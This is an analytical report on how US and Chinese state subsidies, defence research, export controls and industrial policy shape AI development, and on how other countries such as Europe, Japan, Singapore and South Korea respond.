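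Oliveira and colleagues used Qualitative Comparative Analysis, a method for comparing a modest number of cases. The researcher records whether each country meets each of several conditions and whether it reached the technological frontier, which is the outcome in this study. A condition is necessary if every country that reached the frontier has it, and sufficient if every country that has it reached the frontier.

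The table reconstructs the scores. Inkstick reports the chip scores, and the investment and military integration scores follow from the study's conclusion. The scores marked "inferred" are the most likely, because under the study's method private dynamism or strict regulation would have counted as necessary if both countries had scored yes on it.

| Condition | United States | China | Necessary? |
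| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government investment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military integration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private-sector dynamism | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No |
| Dependence on foreign chips | Yes | No | No |
| Strict regulation | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No |
| *Outcome: at the frontier* | Yes | Yes | |

### Why two successes cannot settle the question

When the only two countries compared are both successful, any feature they share passes the test for necessity. The United States and China also both have more than 300 million people, nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. A large population may well help a country's AI companies, while the Security Council seat surely does not, but this method provides no way to distinguish between them.

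The test for sufficiency is even less useful here. It measures the share of countries with a condition that reached the frontier, which is always 100 percent when the sample contains no failures. Even dependence on foreign chips counts as sufficient for AI leadership, because the only country with that condition is the United States, which relies on Taiwan for chips. Five yes-or-no conditions also allow 32 combinations, and the two countries cover only two of them.

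The result therefore depends heavily on the scores, and China's apparent "no" on private dynamism is hard to defend. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pay for most of their own computing, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. If that score is changed to "yes", private dynamism passes the same tests as government investment.

Including a country without a frontier model, such as Russia, makes the comparison more informative. Russia spends about 7 percent of its GDP on defence, uses AI in its drones in Ukraine and has a state-controlled bank, Sberbank, that develops language models. It could score yes on government investment and military integration but no on private dynamism.

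| Condition | Successes that have it | Countries with it that succeeded, without Russia | The same, with Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government investment | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Military integration | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Private dynamism, if China scores no | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Private dynamism, if China scores yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

State investment and military integration still look necessary, but even together they are no longer sufficient. If China scores yes on private dynamism, that becomes the only one of these conditions that separates the United States and China from Russia. That would not prove private companies are decisive, though. Israel has many successful technology companies but no frontier model, so adding it would reduce the last row to two out of three.

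Russia may invest far too little in AI to count as a yes in the study, but then the amount matters, and a yes-or-no score doesn't record it. If only spending on the American or Chinese scale counts, the condition mostly identifies very large economies.

Progress in AI may also lead to state support, since a government has more reason to invest in AI and buy it for the armed forces when its companies are already good at it. The order of events in both countries fits this. Chinese state funds bought shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot after those companies became famous, and the Pentagon made its largest agreements with American developers in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

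According to Inkstick, Oliveira and colleagues want later research to include the European Union, Japan and India. In *Impact of USA-China Technological Rivalry on Global Innovation and Economic Competitiveness*, Xu and Liu (2025) also compared the United States and China but reached a different conclusion. They examined 99 official documents, along with statistics on five technologies, and concluded that China's state-led model produces quantity while the American market keeps the lead in quality.

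Xu and Liu's patent figures support the first half of that conclusion, with 1.68 million Chinese applications in 2023 and about 600,000 American ones. Their figures on papers in leading scientific journals fit the second half poorly, because China overtook the United States on that measure in 2022. They also contrast the roughly $6 million cost of training DeepSeek's R1 with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies invested, but this compares one training run with spending by entire companies.

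### Defence research and companies' own research

When a government pays for military research, companies may cut their own research because public money now covers it. They may instead do more, because the public project has trained engineers or paid for equipment that makes further research cheaper. Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023) tested which happens in *The intellectual spoils of war*, using data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, and on individual French companies.

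Governments often support industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would credit public money with growth that would have happened anyway. The economists avoided this problem by using changes in defence research that they could predict without looking at an industry's prospects. If a country expands military research after a terrorist attack, for example, its aircraft makers receive more money whether or not their business is about to grow.

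One study found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. The extra private research also raised productivity. Private research in the same industry increased in other countries too, so they shared some of the benefit.

Public and private research plausibly support each other in AI too. Nvidia's CUDA software, for instance, followed earlier work at Stanford that the Pentagon had helped to fund. But the percentages don't simply carry over to frontier AI, because private investment is so much larger than the public research budget. A 10 percent increase in the federal budget for AI and information technology research would cost about $1.1 billion, while 5 percent of what the four largest American cloud and internet companies expect to invest in 2026 is about $36 billion. Grants of $1.1 billion are very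 unlikely to bring about that much private investment. Most of the companies' investment is in buildings and chips, but even if only a tenth counted as research, each public dollar would have to attract more than three private ones.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are less optimistic about defence research. They reviewed the major changes in research funding that Congress approved since the Second World War for five agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation. They focused on changes that were largely unexpected and had no clear link to the state of the economy, and tracked American productivity from 1948 to 2021.

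When new funding raised the government's stock of non-defence research by 1 percent, business productivity rose by about 0.2 percent, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that this research returned 140 to 210 percent a year to the economy and accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research raised productivity within 15 years. Companies spent more on their own research at first, as in the study of OECD countries, but the increase later reversed. One possible reason is that defence money goes mostly to developing and improving particular products, while other agencies pay for more basic research. Secrecy may also keep military discoveries from spreading. Fieldhouse and Mertens accept that the benefits might take longer than 15 years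 to appear.

The estimated lag between research funding and productivity gains applies to AI better than the exact return does. At that pace, research funded in 2026 would raise productivity between 2034 and 2041. Ideas can spread faster in AI, where ChatGPT appeared only about five years after the transformer was invented. Even so, a research grant is unlikely to affect a race with a lead of six or seven months, although it may affect who is strong in the 2030s.

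### Research during the Second World War

Most studies of public research examine fairly small changes in funding, so their findings may reveal little about a very large national effort. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied one of the largest such efforts. Between 1940 and 1945, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The work included radar, early computing and the mass production of penicillin. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

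Gross and Sampat grouped patents by county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the wartime radar laboratory was based. They measured what share of each group's patents in the 1940s came from the wartime contracts. Groups with high and low shares had followed similar trends before the war.

By 1970, the places with the most wartime research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than places with none. Companies had started up or moved there, and inventors had begun to build on their neighbours' work. The wartime contractors and their inventions do not explain the growth in patents, and it did not depend on continued federal funding.

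The wartime effort also shifted American research permanently towards electronics and communications. After the war, patenting in the technologies the government had funded grew faster in the United States than in other countries. Some of the local growth may have come at the expense of other American towns, but the comparison with other countries suggests that companies relocating within the United States do not account for all of it.

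The study is good evidence that a short burst of public research can have lasting effects on where research happens and what direction it takes. It is weaker evidence of how much a similar sum would achieve in AI now. Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, so the contracts filled a large gap. Today, $9 billion is just over 1 percent of the four American companies' planned investment for 2026, and San Francisco already has a dense cluster of AI companies.

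A subsidised data centre also gives engineers much less reason than a radar laboratory did to move nearby and start companies, because it employs few people once it is running and its users can be anywhere. Chip factories are closer to the factories that the government financed during the war, which Gross and Sampat also mention. Garin and Rothbaum found that counties with these wartime factories had more manufacturing jobs and higher incomes for decades. By that precedent, Arizona could benefit from its new chip factories for a long time, even if they do not speed up AI.

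### Letting companies propose the idea

How the military writes a contract can matter as much as the amount it pays. The US Air Force runs research competitions for small companies. Traditionally, it specified exactly what it wanted, such as a coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

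*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the winners with the losers. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force gave awards to those ranked above a cutoff. A company just above the cutoff should be very similar to one just below it, so later differences between them probably come from the award. The main sample covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

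| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon contract outside the programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
| At least one patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did make a company more likely to win another award from the same programme, so the Air Force kept paying companies whose work it did not adopt.

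The open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, but that does not fully explain the difference. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the conventional programme, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think an open award lets a company show investors that the military wants a product it is already developing for other customers. The defence company Anduril won its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023.

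The lesson about contract design applies to AI. The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements are similarly open, so they are more promising than contracts with long lists of specifications. The effect on investment does not extend to the leading developers, because a small Air Force award can draw investors' attention to an unknown start-up, but the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 already knew about the company. Open contracts are more likely to speed up small companies that make drones, specialised chips or software based on existing models.

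### The cost of Chinese industrial policy

A policy can succeed in its chosen industry and still make the country poorer. In *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimated the cost of such policy across all the industries that Beijing favours. They used listed companies' financial reports and the official land registry to measure how much help companies received, then compared each industry's output with what it would be in an economy without such distortions.

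They put the cost to public budgets at about 4 percent of GDP a year. The more detailed figures in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China’s Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America* add up to 4.4 percent for 2023:

- cash subsidies, 2.0 percent
- tax benefits, 1.5 percent
- cheap land, 0.5 percent
- cheap credit, 0.4 percent

The IMF's estimate of China's state support is equivalent to nearly $800 billion a year in an economy of about $18 trillion. State aid in the European Union was about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2022, according to The Edge Singapore, which also reported that China disputes the IMF's estimates of the scale and waste of its policies.

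Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that the policies lower China's productivity by about 1.2 percent, because labour and capital go to less productive uses. Subsidised industries produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers make other industries produce too little. For example, a subsidy might draw an engineer from a company where her work is worth $100,000 a year to a chip maker where it is worth $80,000. The chip industry would gain $80,000 of output a year, but the country's total output would fall by $20,000.

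The estimate therefore does not show that industrial policy has failed in AI. The IMF economists acknowledge in *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, a column reprinted in NewsDay, that the policies helped develop particular industries and technologies. In December 2025, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, praised China's readiness for AI but urged Beijing to scale back support for selected companies (Business Day, *IMF urges China to make 'brave choices'*, 2025).

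The figure is also an average over industries as different as shipbuilding and solar power, and its data on listed companies leave out some of the most important AI developers, including ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are private. Such an estimate can also miss gains that arrive later, such as the skills engineers acquire at a company that loses money, and Beijing hopes for gains of this kind in chips.

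The mechanism does carry over. Local governments compete to subsidise the same national priorities, which left China with idle data centres while its best developers were short of chips. Beijing has responded by taking more control, but DiPippo and colleagues warn that this could suppress the local experiments behind many of China's earlier successes.

### Why the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed

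Oliveira and colleagues attribute China's progress partly to state coordination, citing users' votes on the Arena website as evidence. According to Inkstick, the best American models were about 9 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones in early 2024 and less than 2 percent ahead a year later. But the lead was about 2.6 percent in March 2026, and estimates of the lead in months show no sign of further narrowing after early 2025. A good explanation has to account for both the rapid narrowing in 2024 and the lack of clear narrowing since.

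No large new state programme explains why the gap between US and Chinese models shrank so much in 2024. Beijing published its AI plan in 2017 and began its national computing programme in 2022, and the national AI fund started in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek, whose models did the most to narrow the gap, had no outside investors until 2026.

Public universities helped over a longer period by training many of DeepSeek's researchers. Hiratuka and Digues, writing in the *Brazilian Journal of Political Economy*, emphasise public science and technology policy in their account of China's rise in AI, but they also describe strong participation by companies such as Alibaba.

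Competition between private companies fits the timing better. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model so cheap to run that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. Companies that had to sell at those prices had a strong reason to find more efficient designs. But American developers compete fiercely too, so competition helps explain why models improved quickly in both countries but does not by itself explain why Chinese models improved faster.

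Open research helps explain the difference, because followers gain more from published results than leaders do. Chinese developers could study the transformer, Meta's Llama models and thousands of papers without paying for the failed experiments behind them. Even a product whose details are secret can show that an approach works. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a description of its methods. If American companies now publish less, that would also help explain why the gap stopped shrinking.

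Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets Chinese developers copy some abilities more directly, at a small fraction of the original cost. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation fits the pattern because it can bring a developer close to the leader but makes it hard to overtake.

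The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has saved Chinese developers more than six months. That is a large effect, but it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that helps developers do more with less computing. Open research may have saved some of that time, as may clever engineering like DeepSeek's work on its weakened Nvidia chips.

Other explanations concern the use of AI more than its invention. *The Multiple Frontlines of the U.S.-China Technological Rivalry* (Canuto, Policy Center for the New South, 2026) argues that cheap, open models let Chinese companies put AI to work quickly, even on weaker hardware. It also points to large-scale implementation, industrial coordination and control of supply chains. State support probably matters more for adoption, since Beijing can press state-owned companies and local governments to use AI. But a country can use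 AI widely without developing the best models, so adoption does little to explain the narrowing gap on Arena.

Open research and distillation therefore best explain why the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Private competition produced companies capable of exploiting them, and many of the trained researchers those companies needed came from public universities. The shortage of advanced chips is probably one reason Chinese developers have not fully caught up.

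### Effects on pace

The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which allows a rough estimate of how much a subsidy could speed up frontier AI. If progress follows computing power, a subsidy that multiplies computing power by some factor brings the next model forward by the time normal growth would take to produce the same increase. In years, this is the logarithm of the factor divided by the logarithm of 4.1, so doubling all computing power would gain about half a year.

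| Measure | Increase in computing power | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US tax deduction for servers | 2.6% | about 1 week |
| $46 billion request for US military computing | about 6% | about 2 weeks |
| Draft Chinese data-centre plan | about 40% | about 3 months |

These figures are high estimates of the subsidies' effect because they assume that companies would spend the whole saving from the tax deduction on extra servers, that the military would use its machines to train frontier models and that factories could make enough additional chips. For the two building plans, the increase is one year of public money as a share of what the leading companies in the same country expect to invest. The Chinese plan could have the largest effect because private spending is smaller in China, but it is also the most likely to run short of chips.

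The calculation leaves out help that money cannot easily buy. If a permit or a power connection on federal land lets a developer open a data centre six months early, the developer gains up to six months at that site, whatever the subsidy is worth. The calculation also leaves out the slow effect of basic research, which probably did more for today's models than any current programme. But neither government can speed up the next model by funding research that will take ten years to produce results.

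Estimates suggest that restrictions slow AI development more than subsidies speed it up. ChinaTalk estimates that the November 2026 rule on rented computing could add about six months to the American lead, twice the gain expected from the draft Chinese plan. The US government appears better able to delay Chinese developers than to speed up American ones.

### Effects on direction

There is stronger evidence that state support affects what companies develop than that it speeds up their work, particularly when they depend on the state for money or data. Wartime contracts moved American research towards electronics for decades, and open Air Force awards brought commercial technology into military use. Access to richer police data led Chinese facial-recognition companies to develop more products for the government.

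Frontier developers have more freedom because most of their revenue comes from non-government customers, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed. The pressure on them is clearest in China, where public support and American export controls both push developers towards domestic chips.

### Effects on location

Public policy most visibly affects where companies put laboratories, factories and data centres. The wartime contracts helped create research clusters that outlasted them by at least 25 years. Tax exemptions have drawn some data centres to Georgia, and cheap power has drawn some to Inner Mongolia. American chip controls have kept much of the world's best hardware out of China.

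Locating data centres in a region does not necessarily bring AI developers there. A company in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia, and one in San Francisco can rent servers in Georgia without hiring researchers there. Research clusters depend on people, so visas, universities and salaries probably influence where the next leading developer starts more than electricity prices do. Chinese government venture funds have spread their investments across many cities, but the best-known model developers are still concentrated in a few large ones.

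## How US and Chinese state support affects other countries

American and Chinese policies affect other countries mainly by changing the supply and price of what they need, such as chips, researchers and access to models. Much of the pressure on supply and prices comes from private spending, which public subsidies increase only a little. The two governments have a more direct effect when they decide which foreigners may buy chips or use models.

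### Capital and computing power

Since 2022 about 82 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and China. The gap in capital is also large. In June 2026 the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, was reportedly seeking €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), according to 24 часа's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Anthropic raised about 23 times as much when it listed its shares, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies together spend $3.5 billion in less than two days.

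The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that only the United States and China can realistically combine enough talent, data, energy and compute to compete at the frontier. The figures support that view for the largest models. But the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 cost only $5.6 million in chip time, so smaller countries with the necessary engineers can afford to train useful models somewhat behind the frontier.

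### Researchers and start-ups

MacroPolo found that 42 percent of leading AI researchers worked at American institutions in 2022 and 28 percent at Chinese ones. Only about a fifth of those who earned their first degree in India still worked there. India therefore paid for part of the education of many researchers who now work for foreign companies and universities. The share who stayed had risen from almost none in MacroPolo's 2019 data, so the loss is not inevitable.

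Some start-ups also leave Europe. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. His count covers all technology companies, and many of those that left probably did so for investors and customers rather than government support.

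### Chips, memory and power equipment

In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which analysts put at about 40 percent of world output. OpenAI may never buy that many, but phone makers and smaller cloud companies have to compete with such orders. South Korea gains as the seller, but its gains depend on the building boom. South Korean chip shares fell sharply in July 2026 when Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*.

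Power equipment is also scarce. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer, and that typical waits had almost doubled since 2021. AI is only one cause of the shortage, because grid repairs and renewable energy account for much of the demand.

The American chip rule of November 2026 further disadvantages companies in some countries, because buyers with an American parent company can avoid the new licence requirement. Microsoft, for example, can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

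### Dependence on foreign models and clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, while European providers had about 15 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. A German company that keeps its data in Frankfurt can still depend on an American supplier that must obey US government orders.

Some national AI projects depend on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, was Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek's V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

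Singapore's Sea-Lion model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. An American company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody abroad can switch off a copy of Qwen running in Singapore. Alibaba could still stop releasing new versions, and Sea-Lion's developers would then gradually fall behind unless they found another base model.

### What the June 2026 cut-off tested

According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 blocked foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and treated Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom like any other foreign country, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington.

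Americans also lost access, but the government first relaxed the order to let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Most foreign customers had to wait until the controls ended four days later.

The episode proved that Washington could cut off an ally overnight, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few companies could have come to rely on it. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes massive disruption for foreign companies and governments but gives no figures. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it, which suggests trials rather than daily use.

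Losing a model that companies had used for a year would be more serious. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, warned that a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could damage Europe's whole economy as well as its defence, because companies are building AI into ordinary work.

### How allies reacted

The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission also called the order another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, a week after presenting plans to do so.

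French politicians from left to right agreed that France needed more independence. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, comparing Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The conservative Bruno Retailleau wanted the state to buy more from domestic suppliers and told Amodei he was welcome in Paris. On the far left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon's party called for UN talks on regulating AI. Édouard Philippe, another former prime minister, proposed giving European companies priority access to low-carbon electricity and passing a law to favour European technology.

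Politicians elsewhere reacted similarly. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders demanded renewed access to Fable 5 and urged the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed his country's high energy costs and its emphasis on safety over opportunity. The politicians gave up nothing by making such statements, and several of the French ones were preparing for the 2027 presidential election.

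Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment like that behind Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe could not compete with models such as Mythos. He instead proposed securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

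A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the export order whatever it had promised its customers. Röttger's proposal therefore depends on the threats. Europe does have leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But restricting sales of those machines would also reduce the supply of chips Europe relies on.

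There is less evidence about how companies and public buyers responded. The News International reported that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies, but it did not show that the order caused this. Mistral gained attention as politicians called for more support for it, though it was already discussing its funding round.

### Free models, falling prices and foreign data centres

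Other countries also benefit from American and Chinese spending. Chinese open-weight models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper to use than closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. The lower prices also attract American companies. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese models grew from 1.2 percent of American companies' use in December 2024 to 58 percent in July 2026. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who compare prices, so its figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

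The price of a given level of AI ability also falls quickly. Stanford's AI Index found that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. A country that waits two years can therefore get the same ability for a fraction of the price, without having paid for the research.

Running a free model still requires expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, storing them requires at least 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing requests takes more. At $2 an hour per chip, 25 chips cost about $440,000 a year. A ministry can afford this, but a small company would more likely rent access from someone else.

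Foreign companies are also building data centres in countries that could not finance them alone. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion of investment in India over five years, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four. The data centres bring construction work, tax revenue and faster service, but they remain under foreign control. This investment can also be uncertain. In November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, although no rule has followed.

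### American export packages

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. Under the programme, now called American AI Exports, groups of companies jointly supply these systems to foreign customers. The Federal Register (2026) lists five required layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming.

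Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026. On 16 November the department approved 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the groups get help from other agencies, faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing. Approval does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

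The rules also limit what buyers can get in a package:

- American manufacturing should supply at least 51 percent of the hardware's value.
- Americans must own at least 51 percent of any company that owns a model in the package. Other open-weight models can qualify if an American company installs and supports them, but Chinese ones cannot.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
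- The lead company must have its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent.

The department can make an exception for a foreign "national champion", but only in a package for that company's home country. Under this exception, an American package for France could include Mistral's models, but one for Germany could not. The rule gives France some local content without helping Mistral export more.

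Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, a business software company, leads one of the 33 groups, but by its own account its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A second route, which opened on 30 November, may do more to create new sales. It lets companies seek help with a single foreign deal and supply only the layers the customer wants, so officials could concentrate on contracts that a Chinese competitor might otherwise win.

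Faster licensing helps a sale go through, but it would not prevent a later order like the one in June. A buyer who accepts an American package gets better technology but remains exposed to US government decisions.

### China's offers

China offers other countries free AI models, training and hardware, and has launched a new international organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and access to a Chinese weather-warning system. This averages 1,000 places a year across more than a hundred countries, so the free models are worth far more to most of them. Kyle Chan, a technology analyst cited by Semafor, thinks China's AI diplomacy lacks substance.

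Malaysia is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million project to give the country more control over its data, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. If it chooses them, it would be the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones. Washington has warned that using these chips could violate American export rules. Huawei also wants to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and American officials are preparing a competing offer.

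Chinese offers have fewer formal conditions, but they carry other risks. The US State Department told Semafor that they lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and to poor technical standards. Chinese developers have not disclosed their training data, and one test found that a DeepSeek-based assistant's answers about chip policy showed signs of Beijing's position on Taiwan. Users can retrain an open-weight model to change such answers, which they cannot do with a closed American model.

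Some governments are trying to use both countries' technology. Chinese companies built Tanzania's fibre network, and the country is developing a national system that will let start-ups choose between American and Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM machine.

Washington may make it harder for other countries to work with both the United States and China on AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership with 23 countries and the European Union on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted but not sent a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The letter warned that joining China's framework as well would exclude them from a US-led coalition.

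In October, Beijing also proposed its own export limits on the weights and source code of its most advanced models. The limits would apply to models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Open-source exports could get automatic licences. The limits would not apply to online access, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), whereas the American order in June covered it.

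Alibaba has already released its newest flagship model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If other Chinese developers do the same, countries that built on open-weight models will have to buy access to newer models or use older ones.

### Frontier capability or wide adoption

People who want their country to have its own frontier model argue that any other position is unsafe, because a foreign government can withdraw access. They also fear that the gap will grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. If a leader starts six months ahead and its private models let it work 50 percent faster than a follower, it will make 18 months of progress in a year while the follower makes 12. Its lead will then have doubled to a year.

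Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, bring most of their economic gains when they spread through many industries, which can take decades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the leading industrial powers by spreading machine tools across its factories, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American companies made wider use of computers.

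Wide adoption can matter more than having the newest model. Suppose the newest model raises a company's output by 10 percent and a six-month-old one raises it by 8 percent. A country where 20 percent of the economy uses the newest model gains 2 percent in output, while one where 60 percent uses the older model gains 4.8 percent. The country with the newest model gains more if the older one is nearly useless for the task, as it might be for defending a network against an attacker with a better model.

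Ding's cases concern large countries competing over decades, and none involved a technology that could speed up its own development. They also concern economic growth, while many supporters of national frontier models care more about security and independence. A country could therefore get most of the economic benefit from foreign models and still be vulnerable to pressure.

Späth takes a position between the two. He thinks that frontier capability is decisive for the United States and China, but that other countries can get enough from models they did not develop, and should choose and diversify their dependencies. His argument relies on open models continuing to catch up within months. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a research paper from the British institute Chatham House, suggests that governments' fear of dependence may lead them to buy alternatives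 even when these are not the best, which would make it harder for the two leaders to dominate the market.

Several measurements could help decide between the two views:

| What to measure | Result that favours frontier capability | Result that favours adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the best closed and open-weight models | Grows from months to years | Stays at several months |
| Companies using the newest models compared with similar ones using year-old models | Much higher productivity | Little difference |
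| Economic growth in countries with similar levels of AI use | Faster where developers have frontier models | Similar wherever the models come from |
| Limits on foreign access | Frequent or long | Rare and short |

The current evidence is mixed. The best open-weight models are still only months behind, which supports the case for adoption. The June order and Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights support the opposing case, because both reduced what foreigners could use. Productivity comparisons would be the most informative evidence, but researchers would have to find companies that differ in little except their access to models. A longer cut-off would make such a comparison possible, but it would harm the companies that lost access.

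## What other governments are doing to compete

No country outside the United States and China has produced a frontier model under its own control. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Other governments have responded in four main ways, and several use more than one:

- They pay domestic companies to build a national model.
- They build or rent public computing.
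- They use defence spending to give domestic AI companies customers.
- They pool resources with other countries, or trade something scarce for chips and access.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry started a contest to build a Korean model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams took part at first. Judges gave up to 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' feedback, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*.

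In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, because it had adapted foreign models instead of training its own from scratch. Requiring companies to train from scratch protects the project from a foreign developer's decisions, but it also rules out the cheapest way to catch up. The ministry then offered an extra place, which Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

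The start-up Motif Technologies did join, but the ministry cut it in August based on the contest's scoring system. Motif 3, the model the company built in the contest, had ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

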